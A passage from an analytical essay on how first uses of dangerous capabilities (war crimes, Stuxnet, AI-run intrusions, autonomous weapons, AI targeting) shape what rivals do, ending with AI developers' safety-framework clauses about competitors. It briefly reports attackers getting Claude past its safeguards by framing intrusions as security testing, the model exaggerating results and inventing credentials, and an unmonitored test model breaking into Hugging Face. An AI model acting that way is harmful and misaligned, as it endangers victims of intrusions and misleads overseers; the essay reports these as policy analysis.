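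Even a survey can act as a precedent. *Breaking Bad?* found that asking Americans for their preferences about war crimes weakened their understanding of their country's legal and ethical obligations, and that telling them the results of earlier surveys could increase their support for such crimes. People who learn that many others would accept a violation may conclude that it is acceptable. The effect of sharing survey results is good evidence that information about other people's views can change opinion without any military threat or advantage. High levels of support in the nuclear surveys should also be treated with caution, since the questions may have produced some of that support.

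### Officials, officers and war games

Members of the public do not decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) used parallel experiments to compare the American public with American military officers and strategists. The officers and strategists were much more reluctant to support nuclear use. Members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons, or cared more about the subject, gave answers closer to those of the officers and strategists.

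Logan's explanation is that most people rarely think about nuclear weapons and know little about them. Someone who answers a survey in a few minutes may not consider what an enemy would do next, while an officer has spent years considering it. If so, surveys of the public overstate the chance that a government would break the taboo. *Nuclear Shibboleths* goes further and argues that theoretical flaws in this research make it harder to understand why nuclear weapons have gone unused.

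But officials do pay attention to the public. In an experiment described in Herzog's *Atomic Responsiveness* (2025), researchers told British members of parliament and British and American officials how much public support a nuclear strike had. High support made them more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a country without nuclear weapons. The effect was less consistent in a scenario involving North Korea. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), public opinion influenced British officials in that scenario but had no significant effect on American officials or members of parliament.

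A first use could therefore affect officials indirectly, by changing public opinion first. There is some evidence that people's views respond to what an enemy has done, and that officials' views respond to the public's, but no experiment has tested both steps together. An effect that is moderate at each step could be small overall. If a first use changed the minds of 20 per cent of voters, and officials changed theirs at a quarter of that rate, only 5 per cent of officials would be affected.

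War games give decision-makers more time, more information and an opponent who responds. Reid Pauly studied the records of 26 games played by American policymakers and officers during the Cold War, and found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents that had none. This supports Logan's finding using a quite different method, although players who knew that historians or superiors might read the record had a reason to look responsible.

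The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider studied the use of cyber weapons in war games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. Players usually held back offensive cyber attacks until conventional fighting had begun, partly because they worried about escalation. They showed more restraint than the American public's preference for cyber attacks would suggest. The games took place after the first known destructive cyber attacks by governments, so those precedents had evidently not made the players treat such attacks as routine.

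Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer later ran a larger set of games, in which 580 players faced a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. They varied whether a team had a secret cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether the team knew that its own system was vulnerable. Teams that knew they were vulnerable did not rush to launch their nuclear weapons before losing control of them, but some gave lower-level commanders advance authority to launch or automated part of the launch process. Teams with the cyber weapon tended to trust it too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

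These results bear more on the benefit *B* that players expected than on the norm. The researchers did not vary whether another country had already attacked a nuclear command system, so their games cannot measure how much a successful precedent would add to the players' confidence.

### A few rivals who know each other

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is the closest behavioural study to competition between AI developers. Its 338 online participants played a game in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step, and unsafe development by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and could then end at any time, with the player in front winning a prize of 100 points. Unsafe choices raised the risk that a winner would lose everything, to a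 maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

The players' payoffs in each round were:

| Own choice | Opponent safe | Opponent unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Players earned 1.4 points more from unsafe development than from safe development whatever the opponent did, so an opponent's unsafe choice did not increase the immediate reward for copying it. Still, for a player who was level in the race and had just chosen safe development, the odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players may have been trying not to fall behind, or retaliating.

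Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe development. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, but they looked for the effect of the opponent's choice only afterwards. They warn against reading the later finding as cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything both players have done before.

Their theoretical model adds a reason to expect a single breach to have lasting effects. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the best of its four simple strategies is to start safe and then copy the opponent's last move. Two players who do this stay safe indefinitely. But if one of them makes a single unsafe choice, the other copies it in the next round, and they take turns making unsafe choices until the race ends. The players could stop this only by forgiving a violation, which the strategy does not allow.

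Real developers differ from these players in ways that could make a breach more or less likely to spread. The players were strangers who could not talk, would never meet again and had no reputation to protect. A handful of companies that have competed for years can warn one another, negotiate, and remember who broke an agreement. Their staff often know each other, which, given Bicchieri's results, could help good examples spread. But the companies have billions of dollars at stake rather than a small payment, and in the game unsafe development endangered the player who chose it rather than strangers.

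No published experiment appears to have isolated how AI developers or their regulators react when a rival developer releases a hazardous system first. In a simple design, researchers could give people who work on release decisions the same description of a model and its test results, and tell a random half that a competitor had already released a model with similar abilities. They could tell further groups that the competitor had faced a large fine, or that it had released the model only to selected customers. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the precedent from the effects of the punishment and the type of release.

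Finding enough participants would be the main difficulty. If half of them would release the model without a precedent and 65 per cent would release it with one, researchers would need about 170 people in each group, or 340 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Fewer people than that probably decide whether a leading company releases its most capable models.

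## What states did after the first cyber weapon and the first military uses of AI

Cyber weapons are more like dangerous AI capabilities than gas or ammunition are. They are software, so anyone who gets a copy can study or reuse it. Governments also mostly use them in secret, which makes it harder to tell which states followed another's example.

### Stuxnet and the comparison with 1945

In June 2010 a Belarusian antivirus company discovered a computer worm, later called Stuxnet, that sabotaged industrial machinery. Its target was almost certainly the plant at Natanz where Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, cylinders that spin at very high speed. The worm changed the speed of the machines and hid the change from their operators.

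*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. It considered Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation. Up to 10 per cent of the plant's centrifuges broke every year anyway, and its output of enriched uranium rose during the same months. Neither the United States nor Israel has openly admitted responsibility, although The New York Times reported in 2012 that they had launched the worm together.

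Stuxnet attracted attention mainly as a precedent. In *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet*, Segal quotes Michael Hayden, a former head of both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, as saying that somebody had "crossed the Rubicon" and that "in one sense at least, it's August 1945". Hayden approved of the attack, but he said in an interview covered in AFP's *Stuxnet was 'good idea'* (2012) that the rest of the world would conclude that someone had legitimized this kind of attack.

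President Barack Obama had worried about the same thing while ordering the attacks. The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015) cites the Times report that he repeatedly warned that any American acknowledgement could help other countries, terrorists or hackers justify their own attacks. Gsponer had no direct evidence that officials thought about the precedent DU would set for nuclear weapons. Obama reportedly did think about the precedent Stuxnet would set, and saw it as a risk of the attack rather than a reason for it.

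Secrecy was supposed to limit that harm, but a programming error let the worm spread far beyond Natanz, where security companies could analyze it. This made the precedent public, but the United States had given no official justification for it.

### What Iran learned

In April 2012 an attack destroyed data in Iran's oil industry. That August, malware called Shamoon wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. Attackers also began flooding the websites of American banks with traffic so that customers could not use them. The main targets were Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase, according to TimesLIVE's *Document reveals escalating cyberwar between Iran, US* (2015).

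A secret NSA memo from April 2013, which Edward Snowden later leaked, blamed Iran for both campaigns. It described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. It also noted that Iran, after the attack on its own oil industry, had shown "a clear ability to learn" from others' actions.

The memo is unusually good evidence that a first use influenced a follower, because it was not written for the public and its conclusion was embarrassing to the government that produced it. It is still an American judgment about Iranian motives rather than an Iranian record. It names the attack on Iran's oil industry, not Stuxnet, as the model for the attack on Aramco. The group that claimed the bank attacks gave a different reason, an American film that insulted Islam.

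Unlike a country that was only watching, Iran had reason to respond because it wanted to retaliate and had the attackers' software on its own computers. The fastest country to follow the first use of gas in 1915 was also a victim. The cases differ in that Iran's most destructive response hit Saudi Arabia rather than the United States or Israel. Anderson and Sadjadpour report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that attacks on Saudi Arabia with a new version of Shamoon began in November 2016.

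### Ukraine's power grid and NotPetya

On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed a set of voluntary rules for conduct in cyberspace, including one that states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure. The same day, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. A year later, a second attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The United States has charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks.

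The same officers were charged over NotPetya, which began in June 2017 as an attack on users of a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread within hours to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and permanently scrambled their data. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Russia denies responsibility for all of these attacks.

NotPetya spread partly through a hacking tool that the NSA had developed and failed to keep secret. North Korean hackers had used the same tool a month earlier in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals. Both attacks used the United States' own work, so it helped the attackers more directly than by setting an example. An AI developer could help attackers in the same way if its model weights leaked.

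It is harder to show that Russia needed the example of Stuxnet. Hackers linked to Russia had disrupted Estonian websites in 2007 and Georgian ones during the 2008 war, before anyone outside a few governments knew about Stuxnet.

### Cyber forces were growing anyway

*The Diffusion of Cyber Forces* (Blessing, 2020) reports that armed forces had been building cyber capabilities since the late 1980s. Formal commands came later. The number of countries with operational cyber commands rose from 10 in 2007 to 61 in 2015, according to a CSO Online article. The United States created its command in 2010, after Stuxnet had reached Natanz, but probably because of much broader plans.

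Craig's *Understanding the Proliferation of Cyber Capabilities* uses yearly data on 95 countries to test whether being attacked makes a country more likely to set up a military cyber unit.

| Cyber incident in the previous three years? | Cases | New military cyber units | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1,041 | 32 | 3.1% |
| Yes | 194 | 19 | 9.8% |

Attacked countries were about three times as likely as others to create a cyber unit, but most new units appeared in countries with no recorded attack. If the attacked countries had created units at the same rate as the others, they would have set up about 6 instead of 19. On the simplest reading, attacks account for the difference, which is about 13 of the 51 new units, or a quarter. This estimate may be too high, because a country with dangerous enemies is more likely both to suffer an attack and to build cyber forces. Secret attacks could make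 it too low.

These numbers are about countries that had been victims, so they do not measure how Stuxnet affected countries that only observed it. Segal thinks Stuxnet's widest effect was to expand people's idea of what was possible, and doubts that it caused much of what governments did next. Governments were also reacting to the constant growth of cyber attacks and to Snowden's revelations about American surveillance.

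The number of states carrying out cyber attacks has also grown. Help Net Security's *Offensive cyber power is spreading fast and changing global security* reports a Geneva Centre for Security Policy estimate of at least 40 by 2019, four times as many as in 2011. Counts vary widely with the method. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Tracker Documents Rise in States Sponsoring Cyberattacks* lists only sixteen states suspected in nearly 200 publicly known incidents since 2005, which include spying and defaced websites as well as sabotage.

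The attacks have mostly remained below the level of war. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Iran calibrated its attacks to respond in kind, and that neither flooding a website nor destroying data amounts to warfare. President Obama took a similar view of North Korea's destruction of data at Sony Pictures in 2014, calling it "cyber vandalism". Even in the war with Iran that began in February 2026, bombs did most of the damage and cyber operations played a supporting part. American and Israeli hackers reportedly disrupted Iranian communications and sensors before the air strikes.

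The limits of cyber weapons probably explain much of this restraint. Engineers restored power in western Ukraine within hours of the cyber attack, whereas a bombed power station can take months to repair. Players in American war games also held back their cyber weapons until conventional fighting had begun. If AI makes cyber attacks more reliable and their effects more lasting, past restraint will be a poor guide to how states will use them.

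### Intrusions carried out by AI

In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers got the model to do this by passing the work off as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made only a few important decisions in each intrusion.

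Several security researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's account. The company had published few technical details that would let others check it, and hackers had been automating parts of their work for years. A company that sells AI also benefits from stories about how capable its product is, even alarming ones. Anthropic acknowledged that the model had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details. China denied any involvement.

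Reports from other companies and from governments have since made the general claim much more believable, although they do not confirm this particular campaign. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack that Google's security researchers attributed to a system called exploit_agent. The tools in that report work fast but leave obvious traces. Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). The true success rate is probably lower than four in five, because investigators are less likely to look into failed attacks. By December 2026 the FBI was warning of AI agents used against governments and critical infrastructure worldwide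 (The Hacker News, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*, 2026).

One attack platform, CyberStrikeAI, appears in several of these investigations. It ran 44 AI agents in operations against targets in Japan (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026). Zorz's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes its use by hackers with links to China. Microsoft connected it to an intrusion at an internet provider, where the attackers planted malicious code on three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026).

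AI-run intrusion seems to be spreading more because the tools are useful than because earlier uses made it acceptable. Hackers who already break the law do not need a precedent to use AI, and spies had been breaking into foreign networks for decades. Better models and ready-made software raise *B*, the benefit of acting, for both groups. "Chinese-linked" and "Russian-speaking" do not mean that a government gave the orders, so the number of states that have adopted AI-run intrusion is unknown.

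There was no clear moment of first use either. Anthropic's case was the first in which AI did most of the work, and Google's was the first in which AI did all of it. First use could have been dated to either case, or to an earlier attack in which AI wrote a single piece of malicious code. Schelling's argument suggests that rivals would find such a limit hard to keep to, even if they wanted one.

### The disputed first autonomous attack

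Militaries face the same difficulty with autonomous weapons. The usual candidate for a first use is a 2020 attack in Libya. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that forces allied with the Libyan government had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating troops. According to the panel, the drones' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator.

The panel did not establish that the drones had operated on their own or killed anyone. Their manufacturer said that the Kargu-2 attacks only when a human operator tells it to. The attack was more than a year old when newspapers first reported it, and no government ever defended it.

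Even if the drones in Libya did choose their own targets, they were not clearly the first weapons to do so. The US Navy's Phalanx, the gun that once fired depleted uranium, has been able to detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically since 1980. Hardly anyone objected, because its targets were missiles. Since the 1990s, Israel has sold a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. The move from missiles to radars to soldiers took forty years, and governments never had to decide publicly whether to allow the next step.

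### AI and the choice of targets

Armies have used AI far more openly to suggest targets, leaving a person to approve the attack. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helped analysts compare information.

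In Ukraine both armies use AI to find targets in drone and satellite images. Many drones can also keep following a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. A person has usually picked the target by then, but the drone completes the attack without supervision. Jamming therefore gives each side a reason to automate a little more of the attack, whether or not anyone has decided this is right.

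The 2026 war with Iran made this kind of targeting faster. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. People could still have checked the targets at that rate, since fourteen officers working around the clock could have given each one about twenty minutes, but the rate alone does not show how much checking took place.

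One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

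### Does practice set the norm before law does?

Bode and Huelss (2018) argue in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that military practice can also create norms, which most scholars look for in debates and treaties. They distinguish fundamental norms, about what is morally right, from procedural norms, about what works in an organisation. A procedure that soldiers adopt because it is efficient can come to seem appropriate, and then legitimate, before the public has discussed it.

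The main example is the American drone campaign. Its routines did not create customary law, which requires states to believe that the law permits or demands what they do. But the routines made further drone use harder to challenge. In a 2013 poll, 75 per cent of American voters approved of the strikes.

The theory fits AI targeting well. Nearly every government says that humans should control the use of force, but someone also has to decide how long a human should look at a target before approving it. If officers get used to taking 20 seconds, that becomes the working definition of human control without a vote in any legislature. The theory's weakness is that outsiders can't always tell a common practice from a norm. An officer who approves targets quickly may think this is acceptable, or may be under orders and short of time.

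Bode and Huelss also expected established practice to make binding rules harder to agree on. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that produced the ban on blinding lasers. In September 2026, the convention's 128 member states agreed on a text defining the weapons. Countries were already developing and using these weapons by then, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

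The wider UN membership strongly favoured controls. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on AI weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A group of seven countries wanted a draft treaty in 2027, after twenty-five days of negotiations. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a slower schedule of fifteen days in each of the next two years.

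On 21 November, after five days of talks in Geneva that ran into overtime, the members agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over two years. The conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some had objected to the word "negotiate". Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down" because it offered no clear path to binding rules.

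Unlike blinding lasers in 1995, autonomous weapons are already in use, and several armies badly want them. The convention also requires consensus, so a few governments that have the technology can hold up the rest. Campaigners named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the main opponents of negotiations. This partly fits what Bode and Huelss predicted, but these governments might have resisted just as hard before using the weapons, because they expected to need them. The 163 votes suggest that practice in a few countries has not yet settled what most governments consider acceptable.

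### How AI companies loosened their limits

Armed forces now depend on private companies for much of their AI, so a company's refusal could in principle restrain a state. In 2018, after about 4,000 employees protested against its work on Maven, then a project for analysing drone video, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other contractors, including Palantir, took over the work. Google's withdrawal did not stop the project, much as Gan's model would predict for a company that holds back alone.

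The main developers relaxed their rules within about a year of one another:

| Date | Company | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Dropped a general ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept one on developing weapons | Clearer rules, and room for work such as cyber defence |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence | Benefits of careful government use |
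| November 2024 | Meta | Opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors | American security and competition with China |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Joined the arms maker Anduril in work on defence against drones | Protecting American forces |
| February 2025 | Google | Removed its 2018 promise on weapons and surveillance | Global competition, which democracies should lead |

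In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI.

The companies' stated reasons suggest that a common cause, more than imitation, led them to change their policies one after another. They cited China and national security, not one another, and they all had the same large potential customer. Meta's announcement came days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool from an older Llama model, which anyone could download. Still, the earlier changes probably made the later ones easier. For example, an employee who objected to Google's new policy in 2025 could not easily threaten to leave for a leading rival that refused all military work.

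Moves to restrict military use have been rarer. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft was enforcing an existing rule against mass surveillance, and it kept its other business with the Israeli army.

### A penalty for refusing

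The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what can happen to a supplier that insists on limits to the military use of its AI. Anthropic already worked with the American military, but it wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, arguing that the law, not a contractor, should decide what the armed forces may do. In early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

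Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It said the contract contained similar protections, though the contract allowed all lawful uses.

The courts have disagreed about the penalty. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. It accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk (law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

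Most theories of norm erosion consider whether other actors punish whoever breaks the norm. In this case, a powerful customer punished a company for trying to keep one. In the follower's calculation, a penalty for refusing adds to *L*, the loss from lagging behind. Before any first use, the invented follower in the earlier table compared 4 with 8 and held back. A penalty of more than 4 for refusing would have pushed the first number above 8, and the follower would have gone ahead without a precedent.

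The government's argument has some merit, since few people would want an arms company to decide which wars its customers may fight. But if that argument prevails, it will be costly for suppliers to promise more restraint than the law requires, and the law barely addresses autonomous weapons.

### Cyber and military AI under the four tests

The United States used cyber attacks against Iran again in 2019 and 2026. The US and Israeli armed forces have also made AI targeting part of ordinary operations. It is hard to tell whether the first user of autonomous weapons used them again, because nobody knows for certain who the first user was.

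**Adoption.** Many states now carry out cyber attacks, and Iran, Russia and North Korea have all destroyed data on a large scale. But Stuxnet broke machines, and few later attacks are known to have done so. Adoption therefore looks rapid across all cyber attacks but very limited for physical sabotage alone. The spread of AI targeting among armies at war is less ambiguous, although the pressure of those wars explains much of it.

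**Acceptance of the justification.** Governments still deny carrying out cyber sabotage instead of defending it, although Hayden feared that Stuxnet would make it legitimate. In 2015 they endorsed a rule against damaging infrastructure. On this test, the norm became clearer after the first use, at least on paper. AI targeting has gained more acceptance. Armies openly defend it as faster and more precise, and the largest AI companies have rewritten their policies to allow military work. But most governments still want rules for weapons that choose their own targets.

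**Spread to more dangerous capabilities.** Hackers moved from attacking centrifuges to attacking power grids, and militaries that first used AI to analyse video now also use it to help choose whom to attack. One sign of a limit is that in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave anything up by agreeing, and compliance is hard to check, but the agreement sets a categorical limit, which autonomous weapons have so far lacked.

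## What AI developers' written rules say about a rival going first

The largest AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards those capabilities require. Some companies also use them to state what they might do if a rival deploys such capabilities first. Similarly, many states joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas in war, on the condition that it would stop binding them towards any enemy that broke it.

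A framework is much stronger evidence of what a company intended when it wrote the document than of what it will do when a rival is ahead, because the company interprets its own rules and can rewrite them.

### OpenAI's rival clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities, and the ability of AI to improve itself. A model counts as "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It counts as "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. It must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be enough.

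The framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then make the change only if:

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it publicly acknowledges the change, and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

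How much protection the last condition requires depends entirely on how careless the rival is. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50 per cent. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 51 per cent and still be more protective. If the rival had no safeguards, almost any safeguard would meet the condition.

But the same condition would limit a cascade if every developer adopted it. After the first company fell to 50 per cent, others could use the clause to loosen their safeguards almost to that level, but not below it.

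The condition on overall risk could be stricter, but OpenAI gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase and decides for itself whether one has occurred. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

A rival's release can also influence OpenAI without OpenAI using this clause. When the safety group decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments" by other companies. The framework does not require a public announcement each time this factor affects a decision, so rivals could influence OpenAI's decisions even if it never announces that it has lowered its safeguards because of them.

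Another problem with rival clauses is that they put at risk people who had no part in the first release. Under the Geneva Protocol, a state released from its promise could use gas only against the enemy that had used it first. A company that loosens its safeguards does little to the rival that provoked it, and the risk falls on potential victims of misuse.

### How OpenAI's rules have changed

OpenAI had earlier said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", Fortune (2025) reported. This limit did not depend on what rivals did. In the 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, explaining that they had played no part in its safety work.

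According to Fortune, some experts praised the new version's clearer categories and its greater attention to models that evade safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, concludes that the new framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it specifies little about how much assurance the company needs.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It uses a much lower threshold for harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under the new framework's rules on accepting risk, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and the rules make no exception for what a rival has done. But OpenAI still decides what is acceptable, and OpenAI (2026) described the older framework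 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

That August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the older framework too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two reasons. The company had found that its forthcoming model Astra might have Critical cyber capability, and during testing another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had been monitoring that model, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Even a well-written safeguard fails if it depends on a company's estimate of its own model and that estimate is wrong.

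In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the model as Critical under the existing framework, which still contained the rival clause.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. According to PC Gamer, the original wording required a temporary pause in training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures.

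Anthropic's promise had exceptions from the start. The first version of its policy allowed it to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because doing so would add little risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted its own clause about rivals in April 2025.

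On 24 February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped the commitment to pause. The new version begins with recommendations for the whole industry, separate from the company's own commitments, and includes an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". TIME reported that Anthropic promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

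A rival's recklessness could justify an exception under the old policy. The new policy commits Anthropic to delay only while it is in the lead, so even a careful rival can end that obligation by overtaking it.

Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because if others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

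Gan's model of competing laboratories gives the argument some support. When one laboratory alone adopts a safer pace, the others slow only part of the way to that pace. But the same reasoning would excuse any company from any burdensome promise its rivals had not made. The argument also rests on the assumption that the company making the promise is more careful than its competitors, and each company probably believes that about itself.

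Critics replied that a promise to pause was useful only if it held under competition. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders considered the change a broken commitment, and that some now thought no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. The change could therefore set a precedent before anyone releases a dangerous model, because another company would expect less embarrassment from weakening its own rules.

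In April Anthropic clarified that it "remain[s] free" to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic 2026, list of changes), but every company has that freedom. The old promise gave rivals and regulators some idea of what Anthropic would do, and they could criticise it for doing otherwise. The new policy instead provides more information, including regular risk reports and some outside review. This may help outsiders judge the danger, but it does not oblige the company to stop.

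Criticism grew on 18 November, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

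The statement shows that weakening a safety rule can still damage a company's reputation. The damage came nine months after the decision, and Anthropic did not restore the promise. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so the statement does not show agreement on what Anthropic should do instead.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

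Other developers have dealt with rivals in less detail. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures in its *Frontier Safety Framework* might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It argued that some safeguards do society little good unless everyone uses them. Unlike OpenAI, it did not require itself to confirm a rival's conduct, announce a change or stay more protective than the rival.

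The risk thresholds in Meta's 2025 framework depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival has already released a model that gives the same help, Meta's model may no longer meet that condition. Meta could then release it without invoking an exception, because the model would not reach the threshold.

| Developer and text | What a rival's unsafe deployment changes |
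|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 framework | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under conditions |
| Anthropic, policy since February 2026 | Anthropic's promise to delay lapses if it is no longer ahead |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 framework | Google DeepMind may not adopt all its own measures |
| Meta, February 2025 framework | Meta's own model may no longer count as dangerous |
| xAI, August 2025 framework | No change to its main numerical limit on misuse |
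| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 framework | No change to its "red lines", but these do not bind companies |

Under xAI's August 2025 framework, its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for certain dangerous information. On its face, this limit stays the same whatever a rival releases. Its usefulness is limited by the quality of the list of test questions.

The closest Chinese equivalent to these frameworks comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI. It proposes red lines that developers should never cross and yellow lines as early warnings. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed safety commitments in December 2024, but these were general promises about matters such as testing and transparency and set no thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

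Companies revise these frameworks often. Anthropic alone issued four versions of its own between February and May 2026, so any comparison quickly goes out of date.

### The case for judging marginal risk

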